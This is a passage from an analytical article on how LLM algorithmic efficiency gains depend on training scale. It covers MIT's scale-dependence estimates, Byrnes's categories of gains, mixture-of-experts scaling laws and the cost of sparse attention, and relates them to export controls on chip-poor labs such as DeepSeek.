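The 22,000 total is still 6.5 times the 3,360 total. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, errors in the exponents and many small innovations could explain the difference. But 22,000 is so uncertain that its rough agreement with 3,360 is weak evidence for either total.

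### One series of models, two rates of progress

If efficiency gains depend on scale, the rate of progress also depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers with the same method, using more compute each time. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs improves by 63% a year because their advantage grows with compute. If the reference is instead a dense transformer, in which every token passes through the whole network, the gain stays at 2x every year, so progress is zero.

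Byrnes (2026) gives a simpler version of this argument in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose the transformer was $N$ times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018's training scale and $10N$ times as efficient at 2025's, and nobody improved it in between. The usual measurement would show a further tenfold algorithmic improvement over those seven years, even though developers had only bought more chips.

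The choice of reference also changes the estimated gain for the lab that goes from 2,000 chips to 100,000. With the exponents from the MIT experiments, its effective compute would rise about 230-fold measured against LSTMs and 50-fold measured against dense transformers, even though the models it trained would be identical. Only the 50-fold figure matters for competition, because the lab's rivals use transformers too.

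A reader of Byrnes's post doubted that the statistical estimates make this mistake, because Ho and colleagues' data include models of many sizes from each period after 2018. If later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, a good fit should in principle have found no progress. But date and compute rise together so closely in the data, as the same reader conceded, that the fit has trouble separating them. Newer estimates have the same problem. Ho and colleagues' later paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), relates a model's score on a combined scale of ability to the logarithm of its training compute, and assumes that better methods shift this line without changing its slope. Its appendix shows how a change in slope would make the gain depend on scale, and leaves the question to later work.

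### What would follow for small developers and for limits on compute

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large budgets gain more from new algorithms than developers with small ones. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, they estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress yields a gain of perhaps 20x, less than the 32x they expect from better chips under Moore's law over the same period. For developers at the compute frontier, they describe gains in the tens of thousands, several times their own revised estimate for 2023.

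They also expect limits on compute, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, to slow algorithmic progress. A developer that cannot scale up cannot benefit from gains that appear only at large scale, and may not notice methods that show no advantage in small runs. Export controls would then do more damage than the number of missing chips suggests. Under the multiplier view, by contrast, a lab with fixed compute would still get the full benefit of each year's new methods.

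Forethought applies the same reasoning to proposed legal caps on the size of training runs. One draft international agreement sets the cap at $10^{24}$ FLOP and warns that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes $10^{25}$ FLOP today would fit under the cap in about two years. Using the first version of the MIT figures, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew historically, but only about every 13 months with compute held at $10^{18}$ FLOP. If the slower rate applied near the cap, the wait would be about three and a half years. It could be much longer, because nearly all of the progress behind the 13-month figure came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

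The chip-poor labs in the export-control debate have far more compute than these experiments used. A cluster of 2,000 H800s running at 40% of its rated speed performs $10^{17}$ operations, about as many as the largest LSTM runs, in roughly an eighth of a second. It would finish the $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP run that represents 2023 in under five hours. DeepSeek-V3, which used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens of text, took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, some 250 times as much as the 2023 run. DeepSeek was already far along the transformer's steeper scaling curve, and it could choose how to divide its compute between model size and training text. The developers who missed most of the historical gain were those training models on a few chips.

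Transformers and Chinchilla's rule are mildly encouraging examples for a lab like DeepSeek, since both were public before it needed them and both become more valuable on a larger cluster. A future method that pays off only at a scale the lab cannot reach would be worrying, especially if the labs that can reach that scale keep the method secret.

The available progress may also depend less on scale than past gains suggest. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept the MIT finding but point out that the leading labs may have found methods suited to large runs because they were scaling up at the time. Developers who knew their compute would stay limited might search for methods suited to small runs, and might find more of them than the leading labs did. This is close to the Brookings argument about scarcity, but it complicates that argument's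 conclusion, because methods found this way may not work as well on a large cluster.

### Five orders of magnitude

The largest LSTM runs in the experiments used less than $10^{17}$ FLOP, and the headline total is for a budget five orders of magnitude larger. In the Epoch AI survey, Anson Ho, lead author of the 22,000-fold estimate, calls this kind of extrapolation heroic. He argues that gains depend on scale and that the strength of this dependence could itself change with scale. Two lines that diverge steadily up to $10^{17}$ FLOP might diverge faster beyond it, or become parallel.

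Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total depends on the slopes by increasing or decreasing the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25%. The result depends on which point of the line stays fixed while its slope changes.

| What stays fixed | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| The fitted loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP | 485x | 35,860x |
| The coefficient $a$, which amounts to the loss at 1 FLOP | 17x | 2.16 million x |

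The wider range deserves less weight because it comes from pivoting the line at 1 FLOP, far below the scale of the experiments. This shifts the line so much there that both extremes imply losses the trained models did not have. Pivoting at $10^{16}$ FLOP is a fairer test because it keeps the line near the measurements. The resulting range is still 74-fold and includes the 22,000 figure from Ho and colleagues. In every case Gundlach and colleagues ran, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain.

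It is hard to judge whether 25% is a generous allowance. The statistical error on each exponent is at most 0.001, far smaller than the gap of 0.026, but the larger risk is that one of the designs was badly tuned. The transformer's exponent of 0.093 agrees with an independent study that found values from 0.092 to 0.106. The LSTM's exponent is harder to check because hardly anyone has studied how LSTMs scale. Gundlach and colleagues tried adding a second layer, which made the LSTM worse at every size, and dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training), which made it worse at the one size where they tested it. But it took the field years to learn how to scale transformers well, and a similar effort might find a larger exponent for LSTMs, which would reduce the 352x figure.

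The models processed only 128 tokens at a time, which probably helped the LSTM, since its main weakness is using distant context. But the LSTM's training signal reached back only 32 tokens, which may have kept it from learning longer patterns it could have used.

The paper's revisions show how sensitive the total is. Gundlach and colleagues' abstract on the website of ICML, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper for 2026, still gives 6,930x. The November 2026 version gives less than half of that, even though the transformer's measured advantage at a loss of 5.3 rose from 6.3 to 7.9. The scale-dependent share barely changed, from "close to 90%" to 88%. The share is therefore more robust than the total, but it covers only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues counted, and they left out two large ones.

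### Data and post-training

They ran no experiments on training data, and their 3,360x excludes their rough estimate of 3x for better datasets. They also left out post-training, in which developers teach a pretrained language model to follow instructions or to reason. Ho thinks the data omission is serious. He notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so his own best guess of 10x a year would imply a million-fold gain between two models with fairly similar algorithms. He finds that hard to believe, and suspects that better data accounts for much of the gain and scale-dependence for much of the rest, though he isn't sure the numbers add up either way. Scale-dependent methods alone also would not explain why models improved over the year before he wrote, when training compute did not grow much.

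In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Their budgets went up to $10^{19}$ FLOP, a hundred times the compute of the largest LSTM runs. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, because loss is not comparable between models trained on different text. At the largest budget, better data gave a 12x gain and better recipes gave a 3.7x gain.

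Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. In terms of compute, however, the gains overlap a good deal. Multiplying the separate gains of 12x and 3.7x gives about 44x, but Patel and Han measured an improvement of 1.57x a year from the 2019 data and recipe to the 2025 ones, or about 15x over six years. They also warn that their models were too small to show many scale-dependent gains, and that careful data filtering may matter less for large models.

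Their annual figure is also useful because it estimates progress with compute held at a low level, where Gundlach and colleagues say progress has been slow. The 76x gain that Gundlach's team could account for in small models, including their allowance for data, works out at about 1.5x a year from 2012 to 2023.

Reproductions of GPT-2 offer a rougher comparison. Cunningham and colleagues put the fall in the time needed to reach GPT-2's loss at 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year. Training time also falls when chips get faster or spend less time idle, so this figure doesn't necessarily contradict the claim of slow progress, even though the target stayed fixed and GPT-2 was already a transformer. Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, against an original cost of about $43,000. He offers one plausible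 breakdown of that 600-fold saving, with 6x from cheaper hardware, 2.5x from better use of it, 5x from better learning algorithms and 8x from better data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations, and together they come to 40x over seven years, or 1.7x a year.

Three different calculations give rates between 1.5x and 1.7x a year at small scale, about half the rate that Ho and colleagues found across models of all sizes. One of the three is a guess, and they cover different years and measure different things, but they support the claim that progress at small scale has been slower than the headline rates. They do not establish that scale-dependence explains the difference, because the headline rates could be too high, as Whitfill's analysis of the data exponent suggests.

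The MIT study covers progress only up to the first half of 2023, which limits its relevance to chip-poor labs more than any of these errors do. A reader of Byrnes's post listed methods from DeepSeek and from Kimi K2, a model by the Chinese lab Moonshot, that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. They included very finely divided mixtures of experts, a compressed form of attention that saves memory, and a new optimizer called Muon. One of the paper's authors replied that these were important but out of scope because of the 2023 cutoff. The study's totals do include mixture of experts, but as a constant 2x gain taken from earlier work, and some later studies find that its advantage grows with compute.

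## The view that some kinds of gain carry over and others do not

Some researchers sort efficiency gains by kind before asking how each changes with scale, because a new learning method, cleaner training text and faster data transfer between chips may not all help equally on a larger cluster.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues asked, with export controls in mind, whether language models would keep improving if nobody could get more compute, and how well advances transfer between small and large compute budgets. They call an advance compute-independent if it gives a similar gain at both, and compute-dependent if it helps little or even does harm at a small budget but helps a lot at a large one.

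Both kinds of gain in the two-way split are good news for a lab about to receive a large cluster. The split leaves out the gains the lab should worry about, which are those that shrink as compute grows or exist only on one kind of chip.

### Seven methods and their estimated gains

Sanderson and colleagues classified seven well-known methods. Several of them change attention, the step in which a transformer relates each token to the ones before it.

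| Method | Estimated gain in training | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 20–50x | dependent |
| Mixture of experts | 7–11x | dependent |
| Sparse attention (each token is compared with only some earlier ones) | 4.8–7x | dependent |
| Multi-query attention (the model stores less data about earlier tokens) | about 1x | dependent |
| Rotary encoding of word order | 1.7x | independent |
| Layer normalisation | 1.67x | independent |
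| FlashAttention (attention computed in blocks, to cut memory traffic) | 1x, but 2–4x faster | independent |

Most of these estimates are based on the training compute reported in other papers, and their quality varies. The estimate for the transformer is among the better ones. In the 2017 paper that introduced it, a small transformer beat the best earlier system at English-to-German translation with about 23 times less compute, and a larger one matched the best earlier system at English-to-French with about 52 times less. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate from their own experiments to a gain of about 77x at 2017 compute budgets, somewhat above this range.

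The estimate for sparse attention is much weaker. The lower figure is the product of a twofold difference in model size and a 2.4-fold difference in time per step. This counts size twice, because a larger model takes longer per step anyway. The upper figure is a saving in time, but in the same table FlashAttention's saving in time counts as no gain. Multi-query attention is in the dependent class mainly because it makes large models more efficient to run, which has little to do with how efficiently they train.

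The 11x figure for mixture of experts comes from comparing two finished models. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse, took 30.84 million on H100s, which have faster links between chips. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that the chips differed and that DeepSeek had made other improvements. They put more trust in the 7x figure, which comes from an experiment that gave a mixture-of-experts model and an ordinary one the same compute per token.

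DeepSeek's saving seems to have come from doing less arithmetic rather than from keeping its chips busier. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token and DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion, which is also a ratio of 11, and the two models processed similar amounts of text. But better data, a better form of attention and better post-training could each explain part of the result. One pair of models also can't show how the gain would change with scale.

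In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a summary of the paper, co-author Josephson (2025) credits compute-dependent methods with perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. On a logarithmic scale, the estimates in the table put their share at 86 to 89%, if the gains multiply without overlap. That is close to the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to scale-dependent changes, but the transformer is the only method counted in both figures. The share also depends on how the team classified methods. Josephson explains that if a method appeared only in the largest models, the team took that as a sign of compute-dependence. Developers might have had other reasons to use a method only in those models, such as the cost of serving a large model to many users.

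### Two small models

To test the classification, Sanderson and colleagues trained scaled-down versions of GPT-2 with nanoGPT, an open training program, at about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Every run lasted 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of a full nanoGPT run. They calculated the gain from the number of steps an altered model needed to reach the baseline model's final loss. If the altered model never reached it, they used the altered model's best loss as the target for both models.

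| Method | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| FlashAttention | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | 3.48x | 1.80x |

The two compute-dependent methods made the smaller model less efficient and roughly matched the baseline in the larger one, as the researchers had predicted. The researchers did not test mixture of experts.

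The compute-independent methods should by definition give similar gains at both sizes, but together they gave 3.5x at the smaller size and only 1.8x at the larger. The larger model used about 2.2 times as much compute, so if the decline continued at that rate, the gain would be gone after one more doubling. That is not believable, because far larger models still use rotary encoding and normalisation, and Gundlach and colleagues found nearly parallel scaling lines for transformers with and without the newer components. Two sizes are therefore too few to show either that these gains are disappearing or that the other methods improve with scale.

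The reported losses also contradict the reported gains. At the larger size, the model with sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, below the baseline's 3.542. It must therefore have matched the baseline within the 50,000 steps, so its gain should be above 1 rather than 0.96. The same is true of multi-query attention, by a smaller margin. If the losses are correct, sparse attention improved with size by more than the paper claims.

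Commercial developers would look for such trends in larger models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a "ladder" of increasingly large models used to test every change to the pre-training recipe of Beam, a language model. It reports little signal in models with fewer than 500 million active parameters, a threshold more than four times the size of the larger nanoGPT model.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that chip controls can slow progress but not stop it, since a lab with little compute can still use compute-independent methods. DeepSeek is an imperfect example of this because, as Josephson points out, its most effective methods were compute-dependent, so its restricted cluster was already large enough to benefit from them.

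### Byrnes's five categories

Steven Byrnes sorts a wider range of improvements in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He says he wrote it quickly and has never trained a language model, and most of his figures are rough guesses.

| Category | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | network design, optimizers | the transformer, then probably under 10x since 2018 |
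| Longer context | attention that needs less memory | important, but no figure |
| Systems work | lower-precision arithmetic, dividing work among chips | perhaps 20x over a crude early set-up, or 3x over one that is some months old |
| Data | filtering, text written by experts, distillation | no general figure |
| Changes that efficiency doesn't capture | learning from human feedback, reasoning, use of tools | none |

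The 10x estimate for the core algorithm combines up to 3x for mixture of experts, under 1.5x for the smaller components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and a guess of 2x for everything they left out.

Byrnes thinks systems work is different in kind because it has a ceiling, since a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time. He gives the example of a company whose chips run at 60% of their rated speed. When it buys more chips, communication gets harder and the figure drops to 40%, until its engineers find a way to bring it back to 60%. They might call that a 1.5x efficiency gain, but the company's efficiency is only back where it started, and its compute has grown in proportion to the number of chips. Multiplying the 1.5x by the growth in chips would count the gain twice.

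Byrnes suspects that Dario Amodei's estimate of 4x a year includes gains of this sort. Over seven years, 4x a year comes to about 16,000x, and he can't see where even 3,000x would have come from. A reader objected that Amodei was estimating the current rate, not the average since 2018. Byrnes changed his wording but doubted that progress had sped up so much, since easier improvements were available in 2020.

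If a lab goes from 2,000 chips to 100,000 and its chips drop from 60% to 40% of their rated speed, it gets about 33 times as much computation instead of 50 times. Restoring the 60% is hard and valuable work, but it only recovers the difference.

Another reader thought 20x was far too high for systems work. Published figures for large training runs range from 30% of rated speed in 2019 to 55% for one run in 2024, with Meta's Llama 4 at 39% in 2025. The difference is less than twofold because most of the work goes into offsetting the extra communication in larger clusters. Byrnes added this point to his revised version. Both estimates can be right, since 20x is the improvement on one fixed set of hardware, while 2x comes from comparing companies that kept changing theirs.

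In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), Hans Gundlach, the lead author of the MIT study, compared savings in time with savings in arithmetic. He used records from an open competition, running since 2024, in which entrants train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. Nearly all the time saved came from doing fewer operations, and everything else contributed a speedup of only about 1.1x. However, the competition began with well-optimised software, and eight chips in one server have few of the communication problems of a large cluster.

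Other replies to Byrnes concerned the boundaries between his categories. One reader argued that reasoning does count as an efficiency gain, because it lets a small model match a larger one that lacks it. The reader also counted synthetic training data as an algorithmic improvement, because better algorithms produce it. Byrnes and a reader also disagreed about DeepMind's Gopher, which matched the scores of two later families of models on a test of everyday reasoning with about a tenth of their compute. The reader called this an algorithmic gain, although nothing in Gopher's published method clearly explained it. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books.

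### A sorting test for a claimed gain

These distinctions suggest four things to check when a lab reports that it has made training cheaper.

| What the method changes | How to tell | What happens on a larger cluster |
|---|---|---|
| The learning curve | Loss falls faster per operation on the same text | The gain stays the same if the old and new curves are parallel, and otherwise grows or shrinks |
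| The cost per operation | Loss per operation is unchanged, but the run is faster or cheaper | Engineers have to win the gain again as chips are added, and it has a ceiling |
| The data | The gain disappears when both methods use the same text | The gain lasts if there is enough good text for a longer run |
| The fit to one chip | The gain disappears on a different chip | The gain lasts only if the new chips have the same weakness |

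Suppose the lab with 2,000 H800s has cut its training cost to a sixth. A better learning algorithm and better data each halved the number of operations needed, and a workaround for the slow links made the chips 1.5 times as productive. The lab then moves to 100,000 chips with fast links, where the workaround adds nothing, so its total gain over its old methods is 4x. If the longer run uses up the good text and the data gain disappears, the total falls to 2x. If the data gain lasts and the algorithm's gain doubles with scale, the total rises to 8x.

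Some methods belong in more than one row. Mixture of experts changes the learning curve, but the whole model still has to fit in memory and its experts have to exchange data, so how efficiently it runs depends on the chips and the links between them. FlashAttention doesn't change the learning curve, but in the nanoGPT runs its speedup grew from 1.3x in the smaller model to 1.5x in the larger one.

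The learning-curve check needs several model sizes. Gundlach describes tricks that work at only one size, such as a certain adjustment to the learning rate, and the founder of the speed competition expects that some of its winning methods won't scale. Beam's developers fit a scaling law to their baseline across the whole ladder of model sizes and treat changes of less than 5% as noise. They also limit the smaller models' data to match the shortage that the final run will face. Otherwise, a very strict filter could look excellent in a short run, which needs little text, but leave too little for a long one.

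Amodei and the MIT group disagree partly because his multipliers also cover systems work and new chips. Even if they used the same definition, they would still disagree about whether the learning curves are parallel. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes constant improvements as more common than changes to the exponent, but a few large exponent changes could still outweigh them. Mixture of experts is the most important disputed case for DeepSeek. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a flat 2x gain, while Sanderson and colleagues expect its main benefits above $10^{23}$ FLOP.

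The dispute is over how much of a chip-poor lab's savings belongs in the data and chip rows. The more of those savings came from copying stronger models or working around slow links between chips, the less would carry over to a new cluster.

Researchers also disagree about whether a lab needs a large cluster to find the methods that work best at that scale. Tom Davidson, who studies the pace of AI progress, argues that labs can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though fewer labs can afford the largest runs. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use hundreds of H100s, more than most other researchers can get.

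## Do gains from mixture-of-experts and cheaper attention grow or shrink with scale?

Mixture of experts and cheaper attention, the two design changes observers most often link with chip-poor labs such as DeepSeek, both reduce the arithmetic a model does for each token. Most of the evidence suggests the gain from mixture of experts grows with training compute, though slowly. The saving from cheaper attention grows with a different kind of scale, the length of the text a model reads, but cheaper attention can also weaken the model's abilities in ways that small tests don't detect.

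### How a mixture of experts saves arithmetic

Each layer of a transformer consists of attention and a feed-forward network, which processes each token by itself. The feed-forward networks hold most of the parameters and do most of the arithmetic. A mixture of experts replaces each feed-forward network with many such networks, called experts, and adds a small network called a router. The router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few that score highest. A layer with 64 experts that uses one per token has 64 times as many feed-forward parameters as a dense layer but does about the same arithmetic.

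Designers of a mixture-of-experts model choose its activation ratio, which is the share of experts that each token uses, and its granularity, which is how finely the experts are divided. A lower activation ratio means a sparser model. If a designer cuts each of 64 experts into eight pieces and sends every token to eight pieces instead of one whole expert, the arithmetic and the parameter count stay the same, but the router can choose among about $10^{17}$ combinations instead of 64. The Chinese developer MiniMax tested a change of this kind on a model with 2 billion active parameters, meaning the parameters used for each token. Replacing 32 experts with 128 smaller ones raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 19.6 to 24.1 and barely changed its MMLU score, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026).

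### A benefit that seemed to fade

The first large study of how this design scales found that its benefit shrank. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models of six sizes with up to 512 experts. A simplified version of the law they fitted is

$$\log L = a \log N + b \log E + c \log N \log E + d$$

where $N$ is the number of active parameters and $E$ the number of experts. The fitted $b$ is negative, so adding experts lowers the loss, but $c$ is positive, so it lowers the loss by less in larger models. Experts helped at every size that Clark and colleagues trained. Extended far enough, though, the formula reaches a size at which they stop helping.

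All of these models trained on 130 billion tokens. With 512 experts and one expert per token, each expert trained on about 250 million tokens on average, regardless of its size.

For a given amount of compute, a mixture of experts performs best with a smaller active network and more training text than a dense model. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Chinese company Ant Group, estimates that the best amount of text for a $10^{20}$ FLOP budget is about 34 billion tokens for a mixture of experts and 22 billion for a dense model. At $10^{22}$ FLOP, the figures are about 320 billion and 180 billion. If both models train on the same fixed amount of text, the mixture of experts falls further short of its best amount, and the shortfall widens as models grow. Comparing the two on equal text therefore understates the gain from using a mixture of experts,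 and can make that gain appear to shrink with scale when it is growing.

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) reversed the earlier conclusion in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* by varying both the amount of training text and the size of the experts. They trained more than 100 models with 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters on 16 to 130 billion tokens. They calculate that a mixture of experts trained with $10^{20}$ FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and that this gain grows to more than 40 times above $10^{25}$ FLOP.

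Most of that gain is already there at the small budget. Their law is

$$L = aN^{-\alpha} + gG^{-\gamma}N^{-\alpha} + bD^{-\beta} + c$$

where $N$ is now the total number of parameters, $D$ the number of tokens and $G$ the granularity. When a developer splits compute in the best way between model size and text, the loss above the floor falls with an exponent of $\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. Ignoring the cost of routing, the fitted values give 0.0645 for a mixture of experts of fixed granularity and 0.0633 for a dense model. The lines are almost parallel, and the gap between them would make the gain grow by only about 26% over five orders of magnitude. The rest of the rise from 20x to 40x has to come mainly from using finer experts at larger budgets. An error of 0.0012 in either exponent would be enough to make the two lines parallel. The largest runs used less than $10^{20}$ FLOP, so the 40x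 figure is a long extrapolation.

### Ant Group's formula

Tian and colleagues trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They set the learning rate and the amount of text according to the budget, and tested activation ratios from 100% (a dense model) down to 0.8%. At every budget, from $10^{18}$ to $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, the sparsest model had the lowest loss. For a given activation ratio, the gain over a dense model rose with the budget. Their formula for the compute-equivalent gain is

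$$\text{gain} = \hat{A}^{\;a + d\log C + \beta \log G + \gamma (\log G)^2}$$

$\hat{A}$ is the activation ratio $A$ plus about 0.016, a correction that limits the benefit of extreme sparsity. Because $\hat{A}$ is less than 1 for any sparse model, a more negative exponent means a larger gain. The paper's text describes $d$ as positive, but the fitted value is −0.076, and $d$ must be negative for the gain to grow with compute. The granularity terms don't involve $C$, so better-sized experts improve the exponent equally at every budget. The best granularity stayed near 12 throughout.

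The formula gives a gain of about 7.2x for an activation ratio of 3.1%, a granularity of 12 and a budget of $10^{22}$ FLOP. This assumes that the logarithm of compute is to base 10 and that of granularity to base 2, which reproduces the reported results. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the gain by about 1.26.

The table compares this with the other estimates. The values at $10^{25}$ FLOP are extrapolations in both studies, and the middle value for Krajewski and colleagues is an interpolation between their two figures.

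| Training compute | Krajewski and colleagues | Tian and colleagues | Gundlach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{20}$ FLOP | 20x | 4.6x | 2x |
| $10^{22}$ FLOP | about 26x | 7.2x | 2x |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | 40x | about 14x | 2x |
| Growth in the gain when compute rises 50-fold | 1.3x | 1.5x | none |

The MIT group assumes a 2x gain at every scale. Forethought disputes this, citing both scaling studies, and concludes that the gain is probably larger and does depend on scale, but it does not determine how strong that dependence is.

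The two studies disagree much more about the size of the gain than about its growth. Tian and colleagues give three reasons for their lower figures. Their basic design used one routed expert in 32 rather than one in 64, they defined granularity differently, and they tuned the training settings separately for each budget, while the earlier team used the same settings throughout. The separate tuning is a reason to trust the lower figures more.

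If a lab goes from 2,000 chips to 100,000, its effective compute, measured against dense models, would rise between 63-fold and 74-fold because the efficiency multiplier grows with scale. With a constant multiplier, it would rise 50-fold. The extra gain is modest and gives the lab no advantage over rivals that already use mixtures of experts, which Tian and colleagues describe as the dominant design for scaling language models efficiently.

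### Testing the sevenfold gain

Ant Group tested the prediction with Ling-mini-beta, a model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active. It trained this model and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens, so the dense model used about seven times as much compute. Their final losses were within about 0.01 of each other, and Ling-mini-beta averaged higher on a set of benchmarks, 45.5 to 44.0.

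The sparse run used roughly $5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, about 17 times the largest budget in the fitted experiments, so the test gives some evidence that the gain grows with scale, as well as of its size. If the gain had stopped growing at $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, the formula would give about 4.9x for this design, and the dense model should have finished slightly ahead. Training both models on the same amount of text probably did little to distort the comparison, because a trillion tokens is well past the compute-optimal amount for either. But the dense model learned faster early on, so a much shorter run would have shown a smaller gain.

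Results on some tasks differ greatly from the averages. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the dense model scored 48.0 and Ling-mini-beta scored 35.7. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) also notes that the benefits of the design vary widely between tasks. The sevenfold gain in loss therefore does not carry over to every ability.

Later work suggests that the Ant Group experiments may have somewhat understated how well the sparsest models perform. Tian and colleagues checked their rules for learning rate and batch size (the amount of text per training step) at activation ratios between 4.7% and 10.9%, but then used models with ratios as low as 0.8%. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) finds that the best settings depend on sparsity, and that neither compute nor the number of tokens is enough to predict the best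 batch size. *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) argues that the division of arithmetic between experts and attention should also change with compute and sparsity, whereas the Ant Group team found that this division mattered little. If the sparsest models had poor settings, the true gain is larger than the formula implies, but it could grow either faster or slower with scale.

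The clearest disagreement from 2026 comes from theory. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, derives an upper bound on a model's error:

$$\text{error} \lesssim N_{\text{act}}^{-2\beta/d} + \frac{N_{\text{act}}}{n} + \frac{R}{n}$$

Here $N_{\text{act}}$ is the number of active parameters, $n$ the number of training examples, $\beta$ the smoothness of the function to be learned and $d$ the number of dimensions in which the data really vary. $R$ is a penalty for the many ways of routing tokens, and it grows with the logarithm of the number of experts. The exponents are the same as for a dense network with the same number of active parameters. On this account, adding experts mainly shifts the curve without making it steeper, so the gain would be close to a constant multiplier.

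But this guarantee covers the worst case for an idealised model, and it uses a different measure of error from the one used for language models. Zoubeirou a Mayaki says specialised experts could do better in practice. The result shows that theory does not yet predict a steeper curve, but it can't rule out the steeper curves found in experiments.

Training sparse and dense models at $10^{20}$, $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, each with the best amount of text and separately tuned settings, would settle the matter. Ant Group's formula predicts gains of about 4.6x, 7.2x and 11.5x for one fixed design, while a constant multiplier predicts the same gain at all three scales. The measurements would have to be precise, because with a scaling exponent of 0.06, the difference between 7.2x and 11.5x changes the loss above the floor by less than 3%. Matching the largest sparse run with a dense one would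 also take about $10^{25}$ FLOP, three times what DeepSeek-V3 used, so experimenters would probably fit a dense curve to smaller runs and extrapolate. All of these gains count only arithmetic, so a slow network can reduce the saving.

### Why attention costs more in long texts

Ordinary attention, known as full attention, compares each token with every token before it. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about half a million comparisons in each attention head (one of several sets of comparisons that run in parallel), and a text of 2,000 needs about two million. The compute for these comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, while the compute for the rest of the model grows in proportion to the length.

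Developers have several ways to cut this cost:

- **Latent attention**, which DeepSeek introduced, stores a short compressed record of each earlier token instead of the full set of numbers that attention uses. This saves a great deal of memory, but each token still attends to all the earlier ones.
- **Linear attention** replaces the comparisons with a running summary of fixed size, which the model updates at each token. The cost rises only in proportion to length, but a fixed summary can't keep every detail of a long text.
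- **Sparse attention** keeps exact comparisons but makes fewer of them. In the simplest version, a sliding window, each token attends only to the most recent ones. In newer versions a small, cheap index picks out the earlier tokens that look most relevant.

Latent attention hardly changes the loss a model reaches with a given amount of training compute, so it adds little to the compute-equivalent gain. Because it helps mostly when memory is limited, its savings depend largely on the chip.

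Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, give formulas from which one can work out how much sparse attention saves. Their index divides the earlier text into blocks of 128 tokens and selects 16 blocks, so each token attends to at most 2,048 others. For a text of $N$ tokens, full attention in one layer takes

$$2 H_q d_h N^2$$

operations, where $H_q$ is the number of heads and $d_h$ the size of each. Their sparse version takes

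$$H_{kv} d_{\text{idx}} N^2 + 4 H_q d_h N \times 2{,}048$$

Compute still grows with $N^2$ because the index scores the whole text, but the $N^2$ term now has a much smaller coefficient. In the test model, $H_q$ is 64, $H_{kv}$ is 4 and $d_h$ is 128. Setting $d_{\text{idx}}$ to 128 as well reproduces the reported 28.4-fold saving at a million tokens. The last column below adds the operations for the model's 6 billion active parameters, at two per parameter.

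| Length of text in tokens | Reduction in attention arithmetic | Reduction in all arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | none | none |
| 8,000 | 1.9x | 1.2x |
| 32,000 | 6.4x | 2.2x |
| 128,000 | 16x | 5.7x |
| 1 million | 28x | 19x |

These formulas don't depend on how much compute the developer has for training. A lab that gets 50 times as many chips saves the same proportion as before if it trains on texts of the same length. It saves a larger proportion only if it uses the chips to train on longer texts.

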